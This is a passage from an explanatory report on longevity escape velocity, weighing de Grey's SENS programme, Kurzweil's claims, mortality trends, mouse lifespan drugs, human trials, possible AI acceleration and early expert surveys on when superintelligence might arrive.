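The estimate came from de Grey's work with the programmer Chris Phoenix. In *A model of aging as accumulated damage matches observed mortality patterns* (Phoenix and de Grey, 2007), they simulated ageing as a build-up of harmful by-products of metabolism. They checked that their simulated people died at realistic ages, then added treatments that repair the damage. Once the treatments were effective enough, a plausible rate of further improvement extended the simulated lives indefinitely.

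The realistic ages at death are weaker support than they seem. *Exponential increase in mortality with age is a generic property* describes a much simpler system that accumulates damage and gets steadily worse at repairing it. The system's death rate also rises exponentially with age, whatever the details of the damage and repair. Many different models would therefore match human death rates, and a match is little evidence of how fast anyone will improve treatments that don't exist.

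De Grey uses the history of flight to argue that medical progress will be steady after the first breakthrough. People failed to fly for centuries, but progress was smooth after the Wright brothers succeeded. Lindbergh crossed the Atlantic 24 years later, the first jet airliner came 22 years after that, and Concorde followed after another 20. De Grey's example ends there, but airlines retired Concorde in 2003 and have not replaced it with anything as fast. If medical progress stopped in the same way, de Grey's patients would die.

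### The death-rate equation

In 2004, de Grey expressed the threshold in terms of death rates, which are much easier to measure than damage. Adult death rates roughly follow

μ(x, t) = A·exp(bx − ρt)

where μ is the yearly death rate of people aged x in year t, and A sets the overall level. The constant b is about 0.09, so the risk of death doubles about every eight years of age. ρ is the rate at which the risk at any given age falls as the calendar years pass, through better medicine, safer roads, less smoking and so on.

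Each year, ageing raises a person's risk of death by about 9% (b) and progress lowers it by ρ. The risk therefore grows at the rate b − ρ and stops rising only when ρ reaches b. De Grey put this threshold at about 10% a year. In his example, 60-year-olds benefit in jumps that average out to about the same rate. Giving a 60-year-old the body of a 40-year-old cuts the risk of death about sixfold, and doing this every 20 years lowers the risk by an average of 9% a year.

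Actual progress has been much slower. *Reductions in Mortality at Advanced Ages* (Kannisto et al., 1994) found that death rates above age 80 had fallen by 1 to 2% a year for women and 0.5 to 1.5% for men since the 1960s in most developed countries outside Eastern Europe. In Japan's official life tables, the remaining life expectancy of a 65-year-old woman rose from 20.0 years in 1990 to 24.6 in 2019, which implies that death rates fell by roughly 1.5 to 2% a year. De Grey rightly criticized a book on the economics of longer life for not considering what would happen if death rates fell by more than 2% a year. But 2% is about as fast as they have fallen at older ages over long periods, and escape velocity requires a pace four or five times as fast.

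### A 60-year-old at different rates of progress

The person in the table is 60 now and has a death rate of 0.8% a year. If death rates never fell, this person would live another 23.4 years on average, about the same as an American of that age. In each row, ρ stays constant from now on.

| Yearly fall in death rates (ρ) | Death rate on reaching 90 | Expected years left at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.9% | 23.4 |
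| 1% | 8.8% | 25.2 |
| 2% | 6.5% | 27.3 |
| 5% | 2.7% | 37.3 |
| 8% | 1.1% | 69.1 |
| 9% | 0.8% | 125 |
| 10% | 0.6% | No finite average |

Most of the gain comes very close to the threshold. Raising ρ from zero to 5% adds 14 years, while raising it from 8% to 9% adds 56. At 10%, the risk of death shrinks so quickly each year that about 45% of such people would never die. This result is only mathematical, because no one could keep death rates falling forever.

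Age at the start also matters. If the 10% fall began today, a 70-year-old would have about a 14% chance of never dying, and an 80-year-old less than 1%. This is why de Grey could say that the first person to reach 1,000 is probably only 5 to 10 years younger than the first to reach 150, who would be a little too frail when the treatments arrived.

The table also shows that the threshold is demanding. If death rates at every age fell by 9% a year for 50 years, they would end up at about one-ninetieth of their starting level. A 60-year-old would then have about the same chance of dying within a year as a ten-year-old in a rich country has today. Medicine alone couldn't sustain this decline, because accidents and violence would soon account for most of the remaining deaths.

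### Kurzweil's four months

Kurzweil claims that people are already a third of the way to escape velocity. He told Science Friday in 2024 that a person uses up a year of life each year but gets "about four months" back from scientific progress. Gander's *When Twilight Becomes Sunrise* attributes a figure of five months to him.

At 60, the equation gives a much lower figure. Remaining life expectancy in a life table rises by about 2.2 months a year if death rates are falling by 2% a year, and by 1.1 months if they are falling by 1%. A four-month gain would require death rates to fall by about 3.7% a year, and a five-month gain would require 4.6%. The Japanese life tables support the lower figures. Between 1990 and 2019, remaining life expectancy for Japanese women aged 65, who belong to one of the longest-lived populations in the world, rose by just under two months per calendar year.

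Kurzweil also slightly overstates how much remaining life expectancy a person loses each year. Someone who lives from 60 to 61 has survived that year's risk of dying, so their remaining life expectancy falls by about ten months, not twelve. At this age, regaining ten months would keep it steady. The usual definition of escape velocity requires a gain of a full year, which would take a ρ of about 11%.

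By 2025 he had made the claim more cautious. In a talk that *Ray Kurzweil* transcribes, he said that people who are diligent about health care and nutrition can get back "as much as" four months. Diligence probably lengthens life, but the gain mostly comes once, as when someone quits smoking at 60. Getting back four months every year requires a continuing supply of new science.

Four months is close to the true yearly gain in life expectancy at birth. In *Are Global and Regional Improvements in Life Expectancy*, Hum, Verguet and colleagues (2015) estimated that this gain slowed from 5.9 months to 4.0 across 166 countries between 1950 and 2010. These gains include the large fall in child deaths in poor countries. Kurzweil defined escape velocity by *remaining* life expectancy in his piece for Fortune, so he can't use them to show how close an adult is to reaching it.

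Hum and colleagues also found the gains shrinking. Kurzweil's four months would have to reach twelve sometime between 2029 and 2035, doubling every three to seven years. Death rates show no sign that this acceleration has begun, though he may think AI will cause it.

### Why gains at birth don't carry over to age 60

If 100 of every 1,000 babies die in their first weeks and everyone else dies at exactly 75, life expectancy at birth is 67.5 years. Saving all the babies would raise it to 75, but a 60-year-old would still have 15 years left.

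The American figures largely follow this pattern. *Compression of Morbidity 1980–2011* reports that life expectancy at birth rose from 49.2 years in 1900 to 77.9 in 2007, a gain of more than three months a year. Over the same period, remaining life expectancy at 65 rose from about 12 years to less than 19, a gain of less than one month a year.

The fast gains in life expectancy at birth also had to slow eventually. In 1900, Americans who had reached 65 could expect to die at about 77, nearly 28 years later than the average newborn. By 2007 the gap was only about 6 years. It would reach zero if no one died before 65, and it can't shrink further than that. Once nearly everyone survives to 65, life expectancy at birth can rise only as fast as old people's lives get longer.

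Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel, the best-known optimists in demography, relied on the long-term trend in life expectancy at birth. *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (2002) plotted women's life expectancy in whichever country had the highest each year. This record rose in nearly a straight line, by about three months a year, from about 45 years in Sweden in 1840 to almost 85 in Japan in 2000. Experts had repeatedly published limits to life expectancy, which the record passed on average five years after publication. According to the encyclopedia article *Aging and Longevity, Biology of*, Oeppen and Vaupel forecast that life expectancy in the healthiest populations would reach 100 by 2060.

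The linear rise in life expectancy, about three months a year, is strong evidence against confident claims of a ceiling but poor evidence for escape velocity. Even if all the gains went to the old, they would be only a quarter of what escape velocity requires, and the rise has not accelerated. Its causes have also changed over time, from fewer deaths among children to fewer among the old, so it isn't obvious why the pace should stay the same once very few people die young.

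*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) found that life expectancy in rich countries probably won't keep rising as fast as it did for people born in the early twentieth century. The paper covers 23 countries and uses cohort life expectancy, the average lifespan of people born in the same year. Among women born between 1900 and 1938, life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years with each year of birth. At that rate, women born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. The paper used six methods to forecast the remaining deaths of people born between 1939 and 2000. All six gave a slower rise, of between 0.22 and 0.29 years per year of birth in the leading country, and none forecast an average of 100 for any of these cohorts.

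Forecasts of this kind have often been too low, so Andrade and colleagues tested five of the methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose life expectancy they could already calculate. The widely used Lee–Carter method underestimated it by 2.4 years on average. Its forecasts for the next 20 cohorts were 3.0 years below the old trend, so this bias might explain most of the forecast slowdown. But another method was off by only 0.4 years and still put the later cohorts 2.8 years below the trend.

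Much of the slowdown has already happened, which is the better reason to believe in it. In Switzerland, smaller gains before the age of 5 account for 54% of it, and smaller gains before 20 account for 70%. Everyone in the study had already reached 20, so these figures come from counts rather than forecasts. When Andrade and colleagues doubled the forecast pace of improvement at all ages, the Swiss gain rose from 0.20 years per cohort to 0.32, still well below the earlier 0.52. If death rates are falling by about 2% a year, doubling the pace gives 4%, less than half of what escape velocity requires.

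### Is there a maximum age?

A fixed limit to human lifespan would rule out escape velocity, whatever happened to average lifespan. In *Evidence for a Limit to Human Lifespan*, Xiao Dong, Brandon Milholland and Jan Vijg (2016) looked for such a limit using the age of the oldest person to die each year in France, Japan, Britain and the United States. This age rose from the 1970s until the early 1990s, then levelled off at around 115. They estimated the chance of anyone exceeding 125 in a given year at less than 1 in 10,000.

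Several groups of critics replied in *Nature* the following year. Dong and colleagues had fitted one line to the years before 1995 and another to the years after, choosing the break after looking at the data. Because the data include only one death per year, a few unusual people can make a rising trend look flat. Jeanne Calment's record, set in 1997, makes the later years look like a decline.

In *The Plateau of Human Mortality*, Elisabetta Barbi and colleagues (2018) followed 3,836 Italians who had reached 105, checking their ages against official documents. After 105, the death rate stopped doubling every eight years and stayed roughly constant, at a little under a 50% chance of dying each year. If that is right, human lifespan has no fixed limit, though almost everyone who reaches 105 still dies within a few years. Critics replied that a few wrongly recorded ages could produce a false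 plateau, because someone who is really 95 is much less likely to die in a given year than a true 105-year-old.

A real plateau in death rates could occur even if these people were still ageing. *Explaining mortality rate plateaus* (Weitz and Fraser, 2001) models each person's vitality as drifting downwards, with random ups and downs, until it runs out and the person dies. Everyone keeps declining, but the frailest die first, so the death rate among the survivors can level off.

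People on the Italian plateau have reached escape velocity as the equation defines it, because their risk of death no longer rises. But they have about a 50% chance of dying each year, so they can expect to live only about another year and a half. A 60-year-old whose annual risk stopped rising at 0.8% could expect another 125 years. Escape velocity therefore adds many years of life only if the risk stops rising while it is still low.

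Dong and Barbi also differ less in practice than they seem to. At the Italian death rate, only about 1 person in 16,000 who reaches 110 would go on to 125. The record can still rise as more people reach 105, but doubling their number adds only about one year to the expected record. Michael Pearce and Adrian Raftery (2021) made a more rigorous calculation in *Probabilistic Forecasting of Maximum Human Lifespan by 2100*, forecasting how many people will reach 110 this century and assuming a constant death rate after that age. They were almost certain that someone would break Calment's record by 2100, and gave a 68% chance of someone reaching 127, 13% for 130 and 0.4% for 135.

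### "Implausible in the twenty-first century"

The demographer S. Jay Olshansky has argued since 1990 that gains in life expectancy would slow, and he has bet against anyone living to 150. He told TIME (2024) that he and his colleagues had predicted the slowdown for the beginning of the 21st century, and they were broadly right. Their 1990 paper also said that life expectancy at birth should not exceed 85 without a breakthrough against ageing itself. They meant this limit for men and women combined, and Japan's combined average was still a little over 84 in 2025, although Japanese women alone passed 85 in the early 2000s.

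In 2024 Olshansky and three colleagues published *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century*. They studied the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, along with Hong Kong and the United States, from 1990 to 2019. Gains in life expectancy had slowed in nearly all of them, especially after 2010. According to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, the researchers expected 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in Hong Kong in 2019 to reach 100, compared with 3.1% of girls and 1.3% of boys born in the United States. They thought survival to 100 was unlikely to exceed 15% for women and 5% for men anywhere.

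The paper defines "radical" life extension as a gain of 0.3 years in life expectancy per calendar year, according to Live Forever Club's *Living beyond 100* (2024). This is a much lower bar than the thousand-year lives the paper's title suggests, and only about a fifth faster than the trend Oeppen and Vaupel found. In the equation, it corresponds to a ρ of about 2.7%, less than a third of what escape velocity requires. If this pace began in 2025 and lasted until 2100, Japanese women would live to about 110 on average. Scientific American reports that 6% of Japanese women would reach 150 under radical life extension.

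The low bar makes the paper more damaging to advocates of escape velocity, at least as far as existing medicine is concerned. If a gain in life expectancy of 0.3 years a year is implausible, a gain of one year a year is much more so. But refuting the paper wouldn't necessarily help de Grey much. A few decades of gains at 0.35 years a year would prove Olshansky wrong and still be far below the one year a year that escape velocity requires.

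His claim extends only to the end of the century, and it has an exception. The abstract says that radical extension is implausible "unless the processes of biological aging can be markedly slowed". De Grey could accept that sentence without changing his mind, because he proposes to slow or reverse ageing. Retellings tend to omit the exception. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article on a longevity news site, opens by reporting that radical extension is "all but impossible in this century". The Harvard biologist William Mair was more careful. In Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024), he described the study as a look back at 1990 to 2019, and the headline adds "for now".

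Andrade and colleagues also allow that medical breakthroughs could make death rates differ from the forecast, and they say their results are not evidence for or against a biological limit.

### Treatments that don't exist yet

Death rates reflect the medicine available at the time. Nobody could have predicted from the deaths of diabetic children in 1910 that insulin would keep such children alive from the 1920s. Advocates of life extension can fairly argue that a treatment for ageing would break the trend in the same way.

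But the trend already includes insulin, antibiotics, heart surgery and other breakthroughs that surprised people at the time. Together they lowered death rates at older ages by only a percent or two a year. Curing a single disease adds little to life expectancy because something else soon kills the patient. Cancer causes roughly a quarter of deaths in many rich countries. If a cure cut the risk of death by a quarter at every age, the 60-year-old in the table would gain less than three years. Another run of successes against separate diseases would therefore probably just continue the trend.

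A treatment that slowed ageing itself would lower b, the rate at which the risk of death rises with age. A drug that halved b from the age of 60 would give the same person about 12 more years, even if death rates never fell for any other reason. Past deaths can't show whether such a drug is possible, because no large population has ever taken one. Blagosklonny makes this point about the 122-year record, and adds that the oldest patients often don't get thorough treatment even for the diseases they have. Some death certificates give "old age" as the cause. The apparent limit may therefore partly reflect how doctors treat people over 100.

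To argue that extreme lifespans are impossible, a critic needs a theory of what treatment can't fix. *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan*, a paper from June 2026, proposes one. It calculates how long people would live if medicine removed every cause of ageing except the mutations that build up in the body's cells. The median is 146 to 194 years, around twice the present figure. That would rule out lives of 1,000 years but still allow everything that Olshansky calls radical. The calculation also assumes that nobody replaces worn-out organs or slows the build-up of mutations. De Grey wants to repair or get around the damage, so he would reject those assumptions, and the paper's result doesn't show that he would be wrong to reject them.

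If a treatment for ageing arrives and most older people take it, the effect will be visible in death rates fairly quickly. Five years after 60-year-olds began taking a drug that halved b, the rate at which mortality rises with age, their death rate would be about 20% lower than it would otherwise have been. Under the usual trend, a fall of that size takes roughly ten years.

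## Laboratory and clinical evidence on slowing or reversing ageing

Nobody has yet shown that any treatment slows ageing in people. Researchers have slowed it in mice with diets, mutations and drugs, and the best drugs lengthen the animals' lives by about a quarter. De Grey wants to undo ageing that has already happened.

### De Grey's repair programme

De Grey and seven colleagues first set out the plan in *Time to talk SENS* (2002). They described ageing in three stages: metabolism produces toxins, the toxins cause some damage that the body can't clear, and the damage eventually makes us ill. Medicine could intervene at any stage, but they expected large gains only from tackling the damage, because producing far fewer toxins would mean redesigning our metabolism, and treatments for the diseases of old age would eventually fail as the underlying damage kept building up.

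De Grey's plan began with nine categories of damage. He later merged hormonal and immune ageing into the others, leaving seven (García-Barranquero and Pérez-González, 2025, *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging*).

| Damage | Proposed repair |
|---|---|
| Lost cells | Replace them with stem cells |
| Harmful cells that won't die | Kill them |
| Mutations that cause cancer | Delete the genes that let cells divide without limit |
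| Mutations in mitochondria, which power the cell | Put back-up copies of the genes in the cell nucleus |
| Junk inside cells | Add enzymes that digest it |
| Junk between cells | Train the immune system to clear it |
| Links between proteins that stiffen tissue | Break them with drugs |

Some of de Grey's proposed repairs are drastic. To prevent cancer, he would delete the genes for telomerase throughout the body. Most cancers depend on this enzyme, which rebuilds the ends of chromosomes, but healthy stem cells need it too, so patients would need new stem cells about every ten years for the rest of their lives.

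The plan also works only if its list of seven kinds of damage is complete. If an eighth kind kills people at 110, fixing the other seven won't keep them alive past that age.

### The dispute of 2005 and 2006

De Grey argued in *Resistance to debate on how to postpone ageing is delaying progress* (July 2005) that ageing research got far too little public money and that open discussion would attract more. Twenty-eight biologists of ageing, including Warner and Anderson, objected in *Science fact and the SENS agenda* (November 2005) that none of the repairs he proposed had ever lengthened the life of any organism. They also argued that his plan needs many uncertain steps to succeed together. If seven repairs each have an independent 50% chance of working, the chance that all seven work is under 1%. If each has a 90% chance, it is about 48%.

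De Grey (2005), in *Like it or not, life-extension research extends beyond biogerontology*, replied that his critics were judging an engineering project as if it were science. He wrote that the separate parts of a car don't move when you pour burning petrol on them, and nobody blamed Henry Ford for that. This is a fair answer to the complaint about single repairs, since other damage might kill an animal before one repair could help it. But Ford could show customers a whole car, and de Grey had nothing comparable. He also accused the signatories of not knowing the work behind his plan, and noted that none of them had attended his recent conference.

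The magazine *Technology Review* and de Grey's own Methuselah Foundation had offered $20,000 to any molecular biologist who could show that SENS was "so wrong that it was unworthy of learned debate". Five teams entered and three met the terms. In July 2006 the five judges, who included Rodney Brooks and the geneticist Craig Venter, decided that nobody had won, though they thought the entry by Preston Estep and his colleagues was the best. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly of Microsoft, wrote for the judges that SENS sat in a "middle ground of yet-to-be-tested ideas", according to Live Science's *One Quest for Immortality Not Quite Science, Experts Say*. He said in the full verdict, which the blogger crabsallover reposted in *Is Defeating Aging Only a Dream?* (2010), that he would personally be surprised if most of de Grey's claims were right.

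The magazine still paid Estep's team its half of the prize, but the team rejected the verdict. Estep (2006), in *Preston Estep et al. Dissent*, complained that no judge had relevant expertise and that the panel had ignored evidence of misrepresentation. His clearest example concerned a study of mice in which genes that should stay switched off became active with age. De Grey had said this activation slowed in older animals. According to Estep, it levelled off only in mutant mice and kept rising at every age in normal ones. If such changes matter to ageing, de Grey's list is incomplete.

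The contest's terms strongly favoured de Grey, because an idea can deserve debate and still probably be wrong. The judges' verdict therefore doesn't contradict the 28 biologists, who disputed whether this plan would work, and work soon, not whether ageing can be changed. Several of them had spent their careers slowing ageing in animals, and two, Steven Austad and Richard Miller, were still publishing on anti-ageing drugs in 2026. De Grey's timetable greatly sharpened the disagreement. His *Is SENS a farrago?* (2006) suggested that the plan might prevent death from old age within decades and give many people then alive four-digit lifespans. A biologist could think that absurd and still expect someone to repair ageing eventually.

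### Drugs that lengthen the lives of mice

The most reliable results come from the Interventions Testing Program, which the US National Institute on Aging funds. Three laboratories test each drug at the same time on genetically varied mice of both sexes, and the programme publishes its failures as well as its successes. In *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs*, Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller (2026) count 14 drugs or combinations that have lengthened life in at least one sex. About 15% of candidates succeed at the first dose tested. Other laboratories had reported that metformin, nicotinamide riboside and alpha-ketoglutarate lengthen the lives of mice, but none of the three did so when the programme tested it alone.

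Rapamycin has the largest effect of any single drug. Doctors use it to stop patients from rejecting transplanted organs, and it blocks a protein called mTOR that tells cells to grow when food is plentiful. Lamming (2026), in *Bench to bedside*, collected the mouse results, including these gains in median lifespan:

| Treatment | Age at start | Males | Females |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapamycin, medium dose | 20 months | 9% | 13% |
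| Rapamycin, high dose | 20 months | 11% | 15% |
| Rapamycin, high dose | 9 months | 23% | 26% |
| Rapamycin, every other week | 6 months | 17% | 17% |
| The same, plus the cancer drug trametinib | 6 months | 27% | 35% |

A 20-month-old mouse is roughly comparable to a 60-year-old person, so the first two rows matter most to people who are already old. The gains in those rows are two and a half to four and a half months of mouse life. In this table, a late start gives only about half the gain of an early one at the same dose, although Austad and colleagues describe the benefit of starting in midlife as essentially complete.

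Percentage gains in lifespan can also be misleading when the untreated mice die young. In one experiment in Lamming's collection, treated males lived 43% longer than untreated males, but the untreated males lived only 509 days. The treated males lived about 728 days, which is less than the untreated mice lived in most of the other experiments.

Combining drugs helps somewhat. In *Lifespan benefits for the combination of rapamycin plus acarbose and for captopril*, Strong, Miller and colleagues (2022) added acarbose, a diabetes drug that slows the digestion of starch, to rapamycin and treated mice from 9 or 16 months of age. Males gained up to 29% in lifespan, the largest gain from any drug treatment in the programme. De Grey's present organisation, the LEV Foundation, began a more ambitious test in 2023 on about 1,000 mice that were already 18 months old. The mice received different combinations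 of a telomerase gene, new blood stem cells, rapamycin and a drug that kills harmful old cells. The foundation eventually aims to add at least 12 months to the lives of mice that start treatment at that age, nearly three times the best late-start gain in the table.

The results also differ by sex, and nobody can explain why. Nine of the programme's 14 successes worked only in males. When started at 16 months of age, canagliflozin, another diabetes drug, lengthened the lives of males but shortened those of females.

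### Repairs tested in people

Removing junk from between cells is the repair that doctors have tested most thoroughly in people. In Alzheimer's disease, this junk includes plaques of a protein called amyloid. In a trial of nearly 1,800 people with early Alzheimer's, the antibody lecanemab cleared most of the plaque, and over 18 months the patients declined 27% more slowly than those on a placebo. De Grey can reply that they kept declining because they still had the other six kinds of damage. Even so, clearing most of the plaque brought only a modest benefit, though many researchers thought amyloid was the main cause of the disease.

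Drugs called senolytics kill senescent cells, which have stopped dividing but don't die. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, an essay in favour of longer lives, compares the cells to zombies because they release inflammatory signals that harm their neighbours. In 2016 Darren Baker and colleagues used a genetic method to remove these cells from mice from middle age onwards, and the mice lived about a quarter longer. Killing senescent cells is on de Grey's list, so this result answered one of the complaints of 2005.

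Trials in people have been less impressive. In 2019, 14 patients with scarred lungs walked somewhat further after taking two senolytics, but the trial had no placebo group. In 2020 a senolytic from Unity Biotechnology did no better than a placebo against knee arthritis. In 2024 Joshua Farr and colleagues reported on 60 women past menopause, half of whom had taken the same two drugs as the lung patients. After 20 weeks the drugs had not reduced bone breakdown. These were small trials of particular diseases, so senolytics could still slow ageing, but nobody has tested whether they lengthen human life.

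Partial reprogramming is newer and closer to what people mean by reversing ageing. Four genes, named after the biologist Shinya Yamanaka, can turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic one. A fully reprogrammed cell loses its function and may form a tumour, so researchers switch the genes on only briefly or leave out one of them, c-Myc, which is linked to cancer. In 2020 David Sinclair's laboratory used the other three to restore some sight in mice with damaged optic nerves.

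In another experiment, published in 2024, the same three genes more than doubled the remaining life of very old mice. From the age of 124 weeks, untreated mice lived about 9 more weeks and treated mice lived 18.5. Total lifespan rose by about 7%.

Life Biosciences, a company Sinclair co-founded, plans to test the three genes in people. American regulators cleared its first trial in January 2026, and The News International still described the trial as upcoming when it reported Kurzweil's forecast later that year. A virus will carry the genes into the eyes of patients with glaucoma or NAION, a kind of stroke in the optic nerve. A first trial mainly tests safety. If it also restores some sight, that will be a remarkable result for those patients but fairly weak evidence about lifespan, because the eye is small and easy to reach, and people don't die from its ageing. Gefen notes that many projects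 in this field aim to treat one disease rather than achieve general rejuvenation.

### From mice to people

About 80% of the mice in the Interventions Testing Program die of cancer, compared with roughly a quarter of people in rich countries. Rapamycin slows cell growth, so it might lengthen a mouse's life mainly by holding back tumours. Researchers disagree about this. When one group examined treated mice at 22 months, nine of ten kinds of age-related change were less common, although only five of the differences were statistically significant. Another group studied a different strain in detail and concluded that rapamycin mostly prevented cancer and did not change the rate of ageing.

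Laboratory mice also live in clean cages, which protect them from infection. Rapamycin suppresses the immune system, and a New York doctor who prescribes it to about 1,500 patients thinks it roughly doubles their risk of bacterial infections. A drug with this effect could easily help caged mice but do much less for older people, who are exposed to more germs.

Long-lived animals may also have less to gain. Mice that can't respond to growth hormone live much longer than normal mice. Some families in Ecuador carry the same defect and rarely get cancer or diabetes, but they don't live noticeably longer than their relatives. Many of them die in accidents or from alcohol, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Underfed rhesus monkeys lived longer than comparison animals in one long study but not in another, perhaps because the comparison animals in the first were heavier. Rapamycin may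 do better, since preliminary results suggest that it lengthened the lives of marmosets, a small monkey, by 15%. A trial in pet dogs is still running.

The evidence on rapamycin in people comes only from short trials. Related drugs improved older people's response to flu vaccine. The PEARL trial, which compared rapamycin with a placebo over 48 weeks, found no effect on abdominal fat, its main measure, though women on the higher dose gained some muscle. In a 13-week trial with 40 previously inactive adults who had started exercising, those on rapamycin managed fewer rises from a chair than those on a placebo.

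If rapamycin's best single result in mice carried over fully to humans, a person who would have died at 80 would live to about 100. That would be a major medical advance, but still far short of a lifespan of 150 years.

Austad and colleagues say that proving that a drug extends human life would take decades and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Supporters have spent nearly ten years trying to raise about $50 million for TAME, a trial of metformin that would count cases of several diseases of old age instead of waiting for deaths. Metformin is cheap and off patent, so no company stands to profit from the trial.

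How long a trial takes depends heavily on the size of the effect. The table shows how long a trial of 6,000 people aged 70, half of them on the drug, would have to run to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. The assumed death rate starts at 2% a year and rises by 9% each year.

| What the drug does | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Lowers the death rate by 10% | About 15 years |
| Halves the speed at which risk rises with age | 7 to 8 years |
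| Lowers the death rate by 20% | 5 years |
| Halves the death rate | About 9 months |

The effect of a treatment that only slows ageing takes years to detect, because treated patients are at first no younger than untreated ones, whereas rejuvenation would be visible almost at once. So if de Grey is right that repair is possible, he should be able to prove that it works much more easily than his rivals could prove that a drug slows ageing.

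### No agreed account of ageing

Biologists trying to slow ageing disagree about what it is. The most cited alternative to SENS is a list called the hallmarks of ageing, first published in 2013 with nine items and later extended to twelve. A hallmark must appear during normal ageing, speed ageing up when made worse and slow it when improved. García-Barranquero and Pérez-González point out that the hallmarks framework defines ageing, whereas de Grey considers a definition unnecessary for medicine. Unlike the hallmarks framework, SENS also treats ageing as a disease.

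Both lists assume that damage is central to ageing, but some biologists doubt this. The simplest version of the idea doesn't easily explain why rapamycin, which isn't designed to repair anything, helps even when treatment starts late in life. *Inflated expectations* argues that the field's old theories had largely failed by the end of the 2000s, and that researchers turned to testing treatments without a new theory to replace them. *Open problems in ageing science* counts 10,808 articles on why we age and still lists the question as open. When Vadim Gladyshev and colleagues asked about a hundred researchers when ageing begins, some said before birth and others in the twenties.

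Without a theory of ageing or a trusted quick measure of it, researchers can learn whether a drug has slowed ageing only by waiting to see its long-term effects. Medicine has often managed without a theory. Surgeons used anaesthetics long before anyone knew how they worked, but they could see within minutes whether a patient was asleep.

### Whether AI will shorten the path

Kurzweil proposes to avoid the long wait for trial results by testing treatments on simulated humans by 2030. Something similar already exists for mice, on a very small scale. Austad and colleagues describe a program trained on the levels of 1,051 substances in the blood of mice given four life-extending treatments, then tested on a fifth. Each of the five treatments took a turn as the one tested, and in males the program correctly predicted longer life every time. But it also predicted longer life for females on two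 drugs that don't lengthen females' lives, which is the kind of error a simulated trial most needs to avoid. Researchers could train the program only because years of lifespan studies in mice had already shown how well each treatment works, and there is no such list of successful treatments for people.

Hassabis's claim is about disease more than ageing. He said in 2025 that AI could cut drug design from years to months or even weeks, and that disease might end within a decade or so. Drug design does seem to be getting faster. Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, and had a candidate in about 18 months. Results from a 12-week trial in 71 patients were encouraging, but took nearly four more years to get.

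The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe has argued for years that designing drugs faster addresses the wrong problem. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, mostly because they are unsafe or the biological idea behind them was wrong. Faster design would bring more candidates to trial without making each one more likely to succeed. An AI that understood human biology much better than we do could improve the success rate, but nobody has shown that an AI can learn that much from existing data.

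Amodei takes these objections more seriously than Kurzweil does. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, the 2024 essay behind his forecast in the table of named forecasters, he accepts that cells and animals can't be hurried and that AI will need laboratories. He argues for a tenfold speed-up because a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drive most progress, and brilliant AI could make many more of them. He also argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The figures in the trial table support this argument, since a trial could detect a halved death rate in under a year.

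He is much less convincing on doubling lifespan. He reasons that life expectancy roughly doubled in the twentieth century, so another doubling to 150 would be "on trend". But medicine can't repeat the fall in early deaths that produced most of the first doubling. He also mentions drugs that lengthen the lives of rats by 25 to 50%, which wouldn't get people to 150 even if they worked equally well in humans.

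All three men are really making a conditional forecast. Let L be a treatment, available before 2100, that would bring average lifespan to 150 if death rates stayed at the level it produced, and let S be superintelligence arriving in time to develop it. Then

P(L) = P(L|S) × P(S) + P(L|not S) × (1 − P(S))

Without superintelligence, the chance of extending human lifespan by nearly 90% looks small, perhaps a few per cent. Humans are already a long-lived species, and no drug has achieved even half that gain in mice. The estimate still shouldn't be zero, because ordinary research could produce unexpected results and cellular reprogramming is a young field.

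With superintelligence the range is far wider, and anything from 20 to 80% seems defensible. Nothing in physics forbids radical life extension. Bowhead whales can live for more than 200 years, so mammalian tissue can last that long. But a bowhead grows from bowhead genes, and rebuilding an adult human to last as long may be harder than designing a long-lived animal from scratch. A superintelligence might also kill everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, and that possibility lowers P(L|S).

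Suppose an enthusiast puts the chance of superintelligence at 80%, and the chance of living to 150 at 50% with superintelligence and 3% without it. The overall chance of living to 150 is then about 41%. A critic who puts the chance of superintelligence at only 20%, but keeps the other estimates, gets 12%. A biologist who accepts the enthusiast's 80%, but thinks even a superintelligence would probably fail to extend human life that far, might lower the 50% to 10% and get 9%. The critic and the biologist are about equally sceptical about living to 150, but progress in AI should change only the critic's mind.

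Nobody will be able to confirm a 150-year lifespan directly for a long time. If a treatment arrived in 2040 and worked perfectly on people who were then 60, they would turn 150 in 2130.

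## Surveys of experts and forecasting panels

The enthusiast, the critic and the biologist in the last example each chose a probability of superintelligence without any evidence. Surveys collect such judgements from people who work on AI or have a good record as forecasters. But a researcher who doubts that human-level AI will ever exist can't honestly answer "When will it arrive?", and survey designers have treated such respondents in very different ways.

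### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013, and reported on it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They then told respondents to assume that it would exist, and asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years of that, and within 30 years.

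The table gives each group's median answers, except in the last column, which gives averages.

| Group | Answered | Even odds of high-level machine intelligence | Superintelligence within 2 years of it | Within 30 years | Bad or extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% | 35% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% | 36% |
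| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% | 19% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% | 21% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 10% | 75% | 31% |

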